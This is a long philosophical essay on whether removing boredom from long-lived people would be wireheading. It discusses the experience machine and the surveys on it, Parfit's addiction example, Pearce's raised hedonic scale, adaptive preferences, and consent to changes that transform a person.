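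Busy Beaver numbers show that some later problems will need new ideas, but they can't establish the stronger claim, because a new idea may matter only to one peculiar machine. Parity was exciting because it applied to much more than the cube. Nobody knows whether mathematics contains endlessly many ideas that broad. If it does, some may be too large for any mind that people could build. In a scenario from Astral Codex Ten, the remaining science might require a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and a brain the size of Jupiter.

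People might make the supply of discoveries last longer by saving some mysteries for later. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom suggested that in a very long life, "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity." If the woman at the lake had 1,000 great discoveries ahead of her and 3,000 years to live, she could have one every three years. Rationing would spare her a brilliant first century followed by 29 dull ones, but it wouldn't add any discoveries, and she would have to stop her friends from telling her the answers.

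Bostrom also suggests that people who ran out of art could shift their criteria a little and learn to distinguish finer and finer gradations. This would change their standard for what counts as the same. Someone who developed a finer ear for quartets would discover interest that was there all along. But if people may lower the threshold for what counts as different whenever they run out of new things, nothing can ever count as dull, and whatever interests them will count as objectively interesting.

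The best hope may lie outside great discoveries. Bostrom concedes that people who seek meaning in the changing patterns of the world, and not only in timeless truths, have a better chance of never running out of material. Wolf also expects that human ingenuity and a changing universe will keep producing new forms of value, as the history of the arts has done. Unlike a law of physics, which can be discovered only once, a friend's news changes every week. This news is seldom profound and may not rate very highly by Bostrom's standard, but it could keep the woman's lunches interesting for 3,000 years, as long as the doctor left her and her friends able to care about what had happened since the last one.

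## Whether removing boredom is a form of wireheading

A driver whose fuel gauge points to empty can fill the tank, or he can glue the needle to full. The glue would stop him worrying, but it wouldn't get him home. Some critics think the doctor is offering the woman at the lake a pot of glue:

1. Boredom is a gauge of how little a person's present situation offers her.
2. Removing boredom alters the reading but not the situation.
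3. What makes wireheading bad is that it alters a reading in this way.
4. So removing boredom is bad for the same reason.

Strictly speaking, a doctor who only removes a discomfort isn't wireheading anyone, because he produces no pleasure. The critics argue that removing boredom still shares a fault with wireheading, because both alter a gauge without changing what it measures. Williams similarly called boredom almost perceptual, but he was writing about lives that had gone on too long. The critics' argument applies to anyone whose boredom is removed, however short her life.

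Astral Codex Ten reports that Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss wireheading reflexively. If a utopia can wirehead people safely, they can always fall back on endless bliss when nothing else works. A critic could accept wireheading as a last resort and still think it a poor substitute for a good life.

### Reward with a constant added

*against against boredom*, a LessWrong member's reply to *Utopic Nightmares*, turns the gauge argument into a toy model that its author doesn't entirely believe. In the model, an agent is anything that observes the world and acts on it, and V is the agent's estimate of how many future states it can still reach. For example, a woman with savings and a passport has a higher V than a woman locked in a cellar. The agent tries to make V as large as possible at some later time.

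After each action the agent receives a reward, R. In the simplest version, R is the change in V, so the agent feels pleasure when V rises and pain when it falls, and it gradually learns which actions raise V. The author then adds a constant, c:

reward = change in V + c

Suppose V starts at 10, rises to 13 and then 15, and stays there.

| After action | V | Reward if c = −2 | Reward if c = 0 | Reward if c = +2 |
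|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

By the third action the agent has reached a local maximum, a peak from which every small step leads down, although there may be a higher peak elsewhere. V is 15 whether c is positive or negative, but the agent will be in endless bliss if c is positive and will suffer for as long as it stays there if c is negative.

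The author thinks that humans have a strongly negative c, since they suffer so much from boredom, and that evolution probably favoured it. Simulated annealing, a search method used in programming, is designed to sometimes take a step for the worse to avoid getting stuck on a foothill. Discomfort at the top of a foothill might keep an animal from getting stuck in the same way.

A doctor who raised c would make stagnation feel better without changing V. The author mainly objects that this "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being". The essay also gives two more cautious reasons for keeping boredom. The first is Chesterton's fence, the principle that people shouldn't remove something until they know why it is there. The second is that people who were content to stagnate would give up any chance of further growth.

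*Utopic Nightmares* accepted both as reasons to wait, but predicted that people would eventually understand emotions well enough to recognise a local maximum. A commenter objected that people can recognise one only by walking far enough away from it. The reply was that people with complete control over their senses needn't search for higher ground, because they could redefine the landscape so that wherever they stood was as high as possible. This is much like a climber staying in the valley and setting his altimeter to the height of Everest, which is what the gauge argument condemns.

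The model supports the argument less well than its author thinks. R measures changes in V, not V itself, much as one glider instrument shows whether the pilot is climbing or sinking but not how high he is. In level flight it should read 0. If c is −2, the agent's instrument shows it sinking when it is level, so raising c to 0 would correct the error. Raising c would falsify the reading only if c went above 0. By the model's standard, a doctor could therefore remove the misery of stagnation without deceiving anyone, as long as he didn't replace it with bliss.

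A constant −2 does not track the opportunities an agent is missing, because a measure of those should move towards 0 as better options run out. A defender of boredom might still argue that −2 is accurate because the agent is missing higher peaks. Agrawal and colleagues similarly viewed boredom as a sign that something else may be worth more.

It is also doubtful that V measures well-being. A man who marries, has twins and takes a job as a lighthouse keeper has ruled out many futures, but he may be much better off. In the model, raising c doesn't give the agent more options. Showing that it doesn't make the agent's life better would require a separate argument that options, or something else besides feelings, make a life good.

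### A hedonist's reply

The driver cares about the needle only because it shows how much petrol he has. A hedonist thinks that pleasant experience is the petrol. On this view, the doctor adds petrol when he makes the woman's afternoon more pleasant. The gauge argument therefore assumes that hedonism is false, so nobody can use it to refute hedonism.

A hedonist could accept a weaker version of this objection, since boredom can also prompt the woman to leave the lake when staying would mean less pleasure. But the weaker objection no longer applies if something else reliably prompts her to leave.

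A theory on which only experiences matter need not favour the operation. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a view he calls Preference-Hedonism, on which one mental state is better than another if the person prefers it, even if it is less pleasant. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A woman who would rather be bored and alert than contented and vague could refuse the operation on the same grounds, but not if the doctor could leave her as alert as before.

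### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism is in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists can give people any experience they want by stimulating their brains. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to his head and believes he is writing a great novel or making a friend. He chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. Nozick asks whether anyone should plug in for life.

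He thinks people would refuse, for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. If he is right, people care about more than how their lives feel, which is the assumption the gauge argument depends on.

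Philosophers long treated this as decisive. In one test, described in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave students Nozick's story. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* reports that only 16% of the 79 who read it would plug in.

The refusals may have less to do with reality than with leaving a familiar life. To find out, De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program in such a machine. Would they like to be unplugged? The Chronicle of Higher Education reports the results for three versions of the question:

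| What the students learned about their real life | Share who wanted to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared above all about living in reality, far more than half should have left the machine, at least when leaving meant a life in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they know, real or not, and that their refusal to plug in is no evidence that they value reality. This is the status quo bias that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is designed to detect. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that risk aversion may also play a part, and points out that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

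His numbers are less dramatic than some accounts suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey article, *The Experience Machine*, mentions only the 13%, which comes from the prison version, where most people would have an obvious reason not to return to real life. Each version had just 24 readers, according to the slides for a later talk by Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student. About half of those who knew nothing about their real life would still have given up everything familiar to return to it. They may have valued reality a great deal, or they may just have been curious to see what was outside, in which case their answers reflected a drive for novelty.

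Weijers tried to write a fairer version, in which readers chose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Of 82 readers, 54.5% chose the machine for him, up from 16% before Weijers made several changes. Cutting distractions from the story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger raised it by 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality raised it by another 12. Only the last change directly removes the advantage of the familiar, so status quo bias may explain less of the original result than De Brigard thought.

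Some people refuse the experience machine because of their friends and families, who seem to be much of what they want from reality. In the 2018 slides, Weijers reports that 42% of 140 American adults thought it best for themselves to accept when told that the machine would give them enhanced copies of the people they loved. Among another 101, who were told that their friends and families had all gone into machines of their own, the figure was 68%.

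Comparing lives that feel exactly alike would avoid some of these problems. Rowland gave readers two equally pleasant lives, one real and one in a machine, and more than 90% said that a stranger should choose the real one. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that readers couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, so even a hedonist had to pick one. Someone nearly sure that only pleasure matters would still pick the real life in case reality matters too, since they would lose no pleasure by it.

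These surveys show that philosophers were too confident about what everyone would choose, but not that hedonism is true, since a majority can be wrong about what is good for people. A critic of removing boredom may still rely on Nozick's argument, but should expect many sensible people to disagree.

### Feelings that fit

The woman at the lake really swims and has real friends, whereas someone in Nozick's experience machine only seems to. She therefore keeps most of what Nozick's readers would miss in the machine. His essay contains a closer comparison, a "transformation machine" that turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. Nozick doesn't say that using it would be wrong, only that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, as though nothing remained to be done.

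In 1989 Nozick returned to the subject and gave a reason that does apply to her, which is that people want their important emotions to rest on facts and to be fitting. He points out that parents wouldn't wish their child a blissful life in which critics only pretended to admire her work and her husband was secretly unfaithful. He concludes that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to".

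This supports the charge better than the fuel gauge analogy does, because a critic only has to prove that a happy feeling is worth less when it doesn't fit what the person is happy about, and doesn't have to prove that boredom is a measuring instrument. It also allows different verdicts on different operations, because some of them might leave the woman with feelings that fit.

People seem to object less when only feelings change. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, offered some participants a pill instead of a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill makes experiences far more pleasant without changing how people perceive the world, and 53% would take it, compared with 29% who would enter the machine. The encyclopedia article warns against treating these as two versions of one experiment, because the choice about the pill is between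 pleasure and appropriate feelings, not between pleasure and reality. About half of those offered the pill would accept more pleasure even if their feelings were less fitting. The pill is therefore a better comparison for the woman's choice, since the doctor proposes to change her feelings and not the lake.

### A desire created to be satisfied

An example from Parfit shows why a doctor shouldn't defend the operation by saying that the woman will get exactly what she wants every day. Somebody proposes to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you go an hour without an injection. The injection isn't pleasant either. But you will always have plenty of the drug, so you can satisfy the desire at once and spend the rest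 of the day as you do now.

Theories that Parfit calls Summative measure how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting unsatisfied ones, each weighted by its strength. Suppose you are addicted to a drug and receive an injection every morning. If each satisfied craving counts for 10, and your lasting desire not to be an addict counts for −200, you break even after 20 mornings and are 3,450 ahead after a year. Parfit finds this absurd, because you have gained a desire and the means to satisfy it but are no better off.

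Parfit considers ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have. But someone in agony strongly wants to be out of that state and would rather not have this desire, so the rule would imply that the agony isn't bad for them. Parfit prefers what he calls Global theories, which count only people's preferences about their life as a whole, or about a large part of it. On these theories, an addictive drug makes your life worse, because you would prefer not to become an addict and would later prefer to stop being one.

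So if the doctor merely gave the woman a craving for the lake each morning, satisfying it would add nothing. But she also gets 10 units of enjoyment a day, whereas Parfit's injection provides none, and nothing in his example suggests that enjoyment doesn't count. Engineered contentment with repetition is worth as much as the enjoyment in it, and satisfying the craving adds no further benefit.

If dopamine mostly produces wanting, the same distinction separates two kinds of wireheading. According to HedWeb, the pleasure may come from opioids acting on the ventral pallidum. The essay also reports that rats with unlimited cocaine, which raises dopamine, do almost nothing but press for more and die within a month, whereas rats with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep. If the cocaine rats want each dose without enjoying it, they are worse off than Parfit's addict, and a hedonist should deplore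 their state as much as anyone.

Parfit's Global theories have trouble with a more thorough doctor, who could make the addict delighted to be an addict. When someone would be glad of whichever option they took, Parfit compares how glad they would be of each. If he would be only mildly glad of an evening at a party but very glad of one at home with *King Lear*, the play gives him the better evening. But the doctor can decide how glad the woman will be. If he makes her ecstatic about having had the operation, this comparison will favour the operation, whatever it was.

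Consulting only the preferences she has beforehand would be too strict, because a boy who hates books could then never benefit from learning to love them. Parfit doubts that preferences can settle every case. He mentions a man, invented by the philosopher John Rawls, who could do important mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass on lawns. Anyone who thinks this man is mistaken about his own good must believe that some things are worth more than others whatever people want. A critic of the woman's contentment also needs a belief of this kind, for example that her days have too little objective interestingness to deserve it.

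### Which changes the charge fits

The charge of wireheading best fits a false sense of novelty. Something is supposed to feel new only if it is new, but Pearce's engineers could produce the feeling every second, whether or not anything was new. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* had this in mind when they said they would rather die than feel the thrill of discovery directly. Asked why, they compared it to a drug that made people happy forever but cut them off from reality.

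Erasing the woman's memory also gives her a false sense of novelty, by a different method. She believes that she is seeing the lake for the first time, but she has seen it before. She may have agreed to the erasure, which makes it less of a fraud, but her wonder still depends on a false belief.

Changing her sameness standard is more like re-marking a fuel gauge so that a quarter of a tank counts as full. The needle still moves correctly, and a driver who remembers the change can tell how much petrol is left. Whether she has lost anything depends on the new standard. Learning to hear finer differences between quartets would make it more precise. But if a slightly different ripple is enough to make a swim feel thrilling and new, her excitement is out of proportion to the difference, and the charge of wireheading applies.

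Ending satiation is much harder to describe as tampering with a gauge. If the quartet is as good at its fortieth hearing as at its first, her falling enjoyment is the inaccurate reading, and the doctor would correct it. HedWeb claims that people tire of every object of desire but never of pleasure itself. Wireheading keeps only the pleasure, whereas a woman who no longer tires of the quartet still listens and responds to it.

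Some pleasures are exceptions because they depend on what the person doesn't yet know. There really is less to enjoy in a joke a man has heard forty times, and his friends would worry about him if he still laughed as helplessly as ever. A sensible operation would preserve the woman's pleasure in the cold water and the music but let her tire of the old jokes at lunch.

The novelty drive isn't a reading, so removing it doesn't tamper with one, just as a driver who loses his wish to travel has not touched his fuel gauge. If it would be bad for the woman to stop wanting to see the far shore, that must be because exploring is good in itself or because she cares about it. Nozick believed exploring is good in itself, and lists it among the kinds of contact with reality that people want. A Summative theory could even recommend the loss. If she wants to explore and can't, her unsatisfied desire lowers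 her total, and the doctor could raise it by deleting the desire. This reverses Parfit's trick and is no more convincing as an improvement.

That leaves the unpleasant feeling, which the charge was originally about. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast gives its owner no useful information about fires, and he deceives nobody by taking it down. Boredom may sometimes be like this. If the woman has a good book, nothing better to do and no wish to do anything else, but still feels the old restlessness after two hours, the restlessness is a false alarm. Removing it would make her feelings fit her situation better.

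The charge of wireheading has more force when boredom accurately reflects a person's situation, as it does for a prisoner in an empty cell. But boredom isn't his only source of information. Someone who has seen a fire and called the fire brigade can switch off the alarm and still know that the house is burning. Similarly, the prisoner can judge that his cell is miserable without feeling miserable every hour he spends in it. Removing his boredom would be wireheading only if it also made him think the cell was interesting, or if he had no other way of noticing that the door had been left open.

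## Keeping the search for novelty while removing the discomfort

Some writers hope to redesign the mind so that people no longer feel the discomfort of boredom but still know when to move on. The woman at the lake could then avoid tedium and still have something to prompt her to leave.

### Better and worse, but never bad

Pearce would keep the search for novelty but remove the discomfort by raising the whole scale of feeling. HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his recent remarks, gives a schematic example. If people's feelings now range from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral, their descendants' might range from +70 to +100. The worst hour of such a life would be better than anyone's best hour today, but some hours would still be better than others.

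One way to convert the old scale into the new one is to multiply by 1.5 and add 85. Suppose a tedious afternoon now feels like −4 to the woman and a fascinating one like +8. On the new scale they would feel like 79 and 97. She would still prefer the fascinating afternoon, by 18 points instead of 12, and the tedious one would no longer be unpleasant. Pearce applies this idea to boredom in the BLTC talk. He thinks a replacement for boredom could do the same job if it merely felt less interesting than "spellbound fascination".

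Pearce doesn't propose +100 all the time because, according to HedWeb, unvarying happiness, whether mild or extreme, impedes learning. A cook who enjoys every soup equally can't tell from her enjoyment that she forgot the salt. Pearce adds that if non-stop bliss were the only goal, people could already reach it with electrodes in the brain, as experiments on rats have shown. He thinks the harder task is to change what emotions respond to, so that people most enjoy what they think most worth doing.

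The argument from obsolescence challenges Pearce's reason for rejecting uniform bliss. If machines can do all the useful learning, a utilitarian who counts pleasure may ask why anyone should spend an hour at 79 when she could spend it at 100. Pearce suggests that brain implants could take over some of pain's role as a warning, and presumably they could also detect a lack of salt. As a negative utilitarian, he can accept the lower score because nobody suffers at 79. But to show that varied bliss is better than uniform bliss once machines do the learning, he would have to say that it matters for people to learn things themselves.

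People might also come to find the low end of the new scale unpleasant. The Princeton students found a game more boring when they had something better to look forward to, so a woman who felt 97 yesterday might find 79 disagreeable today. Pearce points to people with unusually cheerful temperaments, whose moods still rise and fall. They show that a modest version of his plan is possible, but they still have unpleasant experiences.

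### Adding the same amount to every feeling

The toy model in *against against boredom*, which its author used to object to contentment with stagnation, also helps to explain why Pearce's plan could work. The agent's reward for each action is the change in V, its estimate of the options still open to it, plus c. Over a series of T actions, every value of V between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel out:

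total reward = final V − initial V + cT

If T is fixed, cT is the same whatever the agent does, so an agent that picks the plan with the largest total will pick the same plan whether c makes its life miserable or blissful.

Suppose V starts at 10 and the agent can take four actions. If it climbs a foothill, V rises to 13, then to 15, and stays there. If it crosses a valley to a higher peak, V falls to 8, then rises to 11, 16 and 20.

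| c | Total on the foothill | Total across the valley | Advantage of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| +2 | 13 | 18 | 5 |

Crossing the valley wins by 5 in every case. When c is +2, the agent's worst step, down into the valley, brings a reward of 0, so it reaches the higher peak without any unpleasantness. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number wouldn't change the ranking either. Pearce's conversion would therefore leave the woman's choices unchanged, provided she compared totals over a fixed period.

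Simulated annealing, the search method to which the essay compares boredom, doesn't need anything like discomfort. The program picks a random step and always takes it if the new position is better. If the new position is worse, the chance of taking the step depends on the size of the loss and on a setting called the temperature. In the usual version, a step that loses 2 points has a 37% chance of being taken at a temperature of 2 and a 14% chance at a temperature of 1. Adding 1,000 points to every position wouldn't change these chances, because the program uses only the difference between the two positions' scores.

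In *Objections*, Pearce suggests that psychoactive drugs could similarly jolt people out of a rut, though he warns that the jolt from a drug such as LSD is sometimes too violent to be useful.

### When the constant does matter

The result fails if the agent can change how long it lives. Suppose the woman can stay near the lake for another 100 years and finish with V up by 5, or explore dangerous country for 80 years and finish with V up by 30. If c is 0 per year, exploring is better, with a total of 30 against 5. If c is 2, staying is better, with 205 against 190, because the 20 extra years are worth 40 to her. The two options are equal when c is 1.25, and staying is better at any higher value.

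Her new caution may be reasonable, since 20 years are worth more to someone who enjoys them. A negative c would make a short life look better than a long one. But a doctor who raised c could not promise to leave her choices unchanged.

The result also fails for an agent that stops looking once it is satisfied, as people often do. A tenant may take the first flat with a decent kitchen and never see the better one upstairs. Suppose an agent moves on whenever its reward falls below 0. On top of the foothill, V no longer changes, so the reward is simply c. The agent leaves if c is −2 but stays for ever if c is +2, even though there is a higher peak across the valley. Removing this agent's discomfort would therefore end its search.

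The doctor could prevent this by raising the agent's standard along with its mood. If he raised c from −2 to +2 and made the agent move on at any reward below 4, it would behave exactly as before. The woman would likewise have to treat an afternoon at 79 as a reason to do something else, even though she was enjoying it more than anyone now enjoys anything. Pearce wants to raise the hedonic treadmill to a higher level and keep it running. This might help, because people's standards tend to rise as their lives improve, but rising expectations are also a common source of discontent. His design needs people who can notice, without minding, that an afternoon falls short of their very high standard.

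Evidence from brain stimulation slightly supports his view. According to HedWeb, only people who are depressed or deeply unhappy stimulate themselves compulsively. If so, a person who already feels well can put great pleasure aside and do something else. But putting pleasure aside is easier than leaving a very good life to look for an unknown one.

A designer could also remove the search for novelty by accident. A 2026 revision of the wirehead essay on HedWeb describes a creature that likes everything more than people do but no longer wants anything, so it is content to do nothing. The essay credits the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues with showing that liking can persist without wanting. Depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, stops the search for rewards but leaves the pleasure in them intact.

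### A daily round of good moods

Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, proposes a way to make happy people move on even if they don't have high standards. He distinguishes between fast, slow and spiritual euphoria. Fast euphoria comes from exercise, stimulants or the expectation of something great, slow euphoria from hugs and opioids, and spiritual euphoria from philosophy, meditation or psychedelic drugs.

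He thinks people who seek lasting happiness go wrong when they pursue only one of these. Someone on a methamphetamine binge, for example, may spend tens of hours on a single pleasant, repetitive task, such as a game, because the drug reinforces whatever its user is doing.

In his design, each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens a person's response to it and makes another kind easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, wake up full of energy and work hard. In the afternoon they become creative and spiritual, and at night they relax deeply, which prepares them for another energetic morning. They are always happy but never want to stay in one mood for long.

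This design keeps satiation and uses it. A doctor might arrange for each day at the lake to add 2 units to the woman's enjoyment of the hills the next day, and for each day in the hills to do the same for the lake. If she alternated, she would get 12 units at the lake and 10 in the hills, an average of 11. If he simply removed her satiation and she went to the lake every day, she would average 10, so even a hedonist would recommend variety. But variety is better here only because the doctor attached the extra pleasure to switching, when he could have made every lake day worth 12 instead.

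Gómez-Emilsson bases part of his proposal on mood reports from hundreds of thousands of users of a social network, who chose from 176 words. He found that "hopeful" and "relieved" often came between depressed moods and happy ones, while "calm" and "tired" could come before almost any mood. Moods therefore follow one another in partly regular ways, which somebody might learn to redirect. He also cites a study in which 30% of people tended to feel better when they had more energy, 30% tended to feel better when they had less, and the rest showed no relationship between the two, so Link and Leona's timetable would probably not suit everyone.

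A more serious problem is that a change of mood need not bring anything new. Link and Leona could do the same work every morning, have the same vision every afternoon and lie on the same sofa every night. Yudkowsky, who wants novelty in things such as games and theories, would say they were living one day over and over. Gómez-Emilsson insists that good wireheading must not end learning, and he expects people to explore new states of consciousness and sell what they discover. That gives them a reason to explore as long as others will buy their discoveries. After that, they would need a drive for novelty, which a rotation of moods doesn't supply.

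### The music lover and the wife

Wei Dai considers the smaller change of removing particular boredoms. A music lover regrets that his favourite piece no longer moves him as it did at first, and a wife wishes she were still as deeply in love with her husband as she once was. Dai thinks both might well edit these boredoms away if they could. Strictly speaking, they are complaining of satiation, since neither necessarily feels restless.

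He warns that people who remove only some of their boredoms may end up repeating the one thing that never bores them. After the operation, the wife would still tire of her choir and her friends but never of her husband's company. Each Thursday she would slightly prefer staying home to going to choir practice, and eventually she would have given up the choir without ever deciding to. The methamphetamine user who keeps playing his game reaches much the same position in a weekend.

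One of Dai's readers described how ordinary boredom can prevent this. He had answered questions on the programming site Stack Overflow for a few weeks, sometimes for an hour a day, and earned nearly the maximum daily score. He stopped partly because the problems had begun to bore him and partly because his craving for points disgusted him.

Dai adds that regrets about our feelings did not evolve as a guide to rebuilding our brains. Another reader suggested that people mostly feel bad about a feeling when it breaks a social norm. If so, the wife's regret may reflect what people around her expect of a marriage more than what she wants from hers. She would do well to check whether she still has the regret after careful thought before she sees a doctor.

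Dai predicts, without arguing for it at length, that after enough reflection people would choose to reduce some of their boredoms but not eliminate them. The example of the lake and the hills helps show who would agree with him. If the doctor weakens the woman's satiation so that her enjoyment falls by only 5% with each consecutive day instead of halving, her best plan is two days at the lake followed by one in the hills, which averages 9.17 units a day. If he removes her satiation completely, she can have 10 units a day but may never see the hills again.

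A hedonist would choose the 10 units a day. Somebody who thought variety worth more than 0.83 units a day would prefer the smaller operation to that, but she could do better still by having her satiation removed and going to the hills every third day anyway, which would average 9.33. The smaller operation makes sense mainly for a woman who doubts that she would keep going to the hills once she had stopped tiring of the lake. Dai's warning suggests that many people should have this doubt.

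### Can curiosity replace boredom?

If discomfort no longer makes people stop what they are doing, perhaps curiosity could lead them to something else. Bostrom told Power that avoiding suffering isn't people's only motive for improving themselves and their circumstances. Curiosity is another, and it is often pleasant.

Curiosity needs an object, but a person can be bored without knowing what they would rather do. A walker who sees a path disappear behind a hill wants to know where it goes, while a man at a dull wedding may want to be elsewhere before he has thought of anywhere to go. The widely accepted definition of boredom in The Atlantic's *Boredom Is Good for You* allows for this, since it doesn't require the person to have a particular activity in mind.

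A commenter on *against against boredom* compares boredom with teenage rebellion. Teenagers do the opposite of what their parents tell them, and would even if their parents were kings, as if they knew there were better ways to live. They often leave first and look for the better life afterwards.

This matters most when nobody has noticed the best options. Suppose ten activities would suit the woman better than the lake, and she has heard of three. Curiosity may lead her to try those three. To find the other seven, she may have to search without knowing what she is looking for.

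There is some evidence that curiosity and boredom can vary independently. An academic writing in Philosophy Now describes finding the perfect book for a cherished project, looking forward to it all week and being bored within a few pages. Danckert's restless teenager has the opposite problem, because he badly wants something to do but nothing he thinks of attracts him. The methylphenidate experiment is a further hint, since interest in the sums rose without a clear fall in boredom.

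A proper test would measure people's boredom with what they are doing separately from their curiosity about the alternatives. The Princeton researchers asked students how bored they were but not how curious, and the researchers who studied monkeys measured the appetite for novelty but not boredom.

Researchers could give volunteers a dull task in one of two rooms. The first would have a window onto an intriguing exhibition next door. The second would have a plain door and no clue to what lay behind it. Half the volunteers in each room would take a drug that relieved boredom without affecting curiosity, if such a drug could be found. If the drug kept people in the second room but not in the first, boredom would be prompting people to leave even when they had no visible alternative to be curious about.

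Even then, people might not need the discomfort. Robbins's rule for the slot machine relies on a timetable, and the woman could also use one, leaving the lake every hundredth day and walking in a direction she had never taken. But this would work only if she followed the timetable even when she was perfectly happy where she was.

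## Who would decide, and whether the change could be undone

If the woman sets herself a timetable before the operation, her later self may disagree with it. Today she is appalled by the thought of swimming in the same lake for the ten-thousandth time and wanting nothing else. A year after the doctor removes her boredom and curiosity, she is content and thinks her old self made a fuss about nothing.

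The earlier woman has to choose, but that doesn't make her judgment reliable, because people are often wrong about changes they dread. A seven-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting would, if he could, refuse ever to become a teenager who likes it. The later woman's judgment is no more reliable, because the doctor can make her content with almost any life.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster calls preferences like this adaptive, because the fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get. Elster uses the fable to argue against utilitarians who would judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If somebody fenced off the grapes, the fox would say he had lost nothing. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion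 can't justify the fence.

The preface to a later edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues that if preferences could adapt without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so the advice to satisfy them would be useless. Preferences don't naturally adapt that far, but a person's could if a doctor were able to edit any desire.

The fable also counts against the woman who refuses. Nobody has ever been able to enjoy one thing forever. People often say they wouldn't like it, and they may be right, but they may also be dismissing it because they can't have it, as the fox did with the grapes.

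Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, distinguishes the fox's kind of adjustment from character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit their options. He thinks adaptive preferences are bad because they involve covert influence, meaning that the person necessarily doesn't know what explains them. The fox could hardly keep calling the grapes sour if he saw that he did so only because he couldn't reach them.

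By this test, a woman is planning her character if she asks for the operation and understands it, but not if the doctor secretly operates on her in her sleep. Yet if she later learned what he had done, she would probably love the lake as much as ever, whereas the fox would give up his opinion if he learned how he had formed it. Covert influence therefore explains what is wrong with self-deception better than what is wrong with the surgery, where the simpler objection is that the doctor never asked her.

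Elster also noticed that adaptive preferences usually downgrade what is out of reach, while character planning upgrades what is within reach. As Colburn reads him, this describes typical cases rather than defining the difference. It still helps distinguish two of the doctor's operations. Removing satiation makes the lake more attractive, while removing the novelty drive makes the far shore less attractive. The second operation is much closer to what the fox did.

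### Consent before and approval after

Consent is worth little if the person doesn't know what she is consenting to. In a 2019 symposium paper, the philosopher L. A. Paul considers someone invited to become a vampire. A friend who has already become one explains that nobody can know beforehand what it is like, and Paul asks whether anyone should make an irreversible choice based on such testimony.

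The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects several replies. One is that people can draw on similar experiences. Someone who has cared for a much younger brother, for example, knows something about being a parent, and the woman may remember a summer when she wanted nothing but the lake. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some philosophers think other people's testimony can be enough.

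Patients' praise is weak evidence that the operation was a good idea, because patients made content by it would praise it either way. A thousand such reports would show only that the contentment was real, which the woman already knew. Even accurate statistics might not apply to her. Sarah Moss argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a person can rely on such figures only if she knows she isn't an exception. If 90% of patients were glad, but nearly all of them had one great pleasure and little curiosity, a woman who cared most about discovery would learn little from the figure.

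People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad later that they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, stayed at home to write instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day. She also considers a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. The girl would love the child and reasonably be glad she had it, but Harman thinks she should wait. If she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited, so the same reasoning would support both having a baby now and waiting.

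Harman attributes the mother's later preference to a love that the girl doesn't yet have. A preference can be reasonable afterwards without being reasonable at the time of the choice. The woman at the lake might become similarly attached to her quiet life and the person she had become. This wouldn't be a mistake, but it wouldn't show that she had chosen well.

Perhaps the woman should have to agree both before and after the change. Her later approval would be a real test if the doctor removed only the unpleasant feeling, since she would still be curious and might complain that she now explored less than she wanted to. If he removed her curiosity as well, she would almost certainly approve afterward, so her approval would add little to her original consent.

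According to the Open Encyclopedia, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats such choices as a social dilemma and looks for the most value for present and future selves together. Suppose the woman's earlier self rates the edited life at −20 and her later self rates it at +10. If both ratings count equally, the average is −5, so she should refuse. But as with Parfit's Global theories, the doctor could change the answer by making her later self more enthusiastic. If her later self rated the life at +100, the average would rise to 40.

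### Editing other people and making new ones

Someone who edits another person can't rely on that person's consent unless he has asked for it. Elster's argument is most useful here. A prison governor who removed his prisoners' boredom could close the library and truthfully report that nobody had complained. Their silence would not justify closing it, because he had caused the silence.

Parents are in a harder position, since a baby can't consent and they must make many choices for her. If they removed her curiosity, she would grow up without missing it, so her contentment wouldn't prove that they had chosen well. They could more easily justify relieving a restlessness so severe that she couldn't finish a book or a conversation, because she could then do more of what she might later care about.

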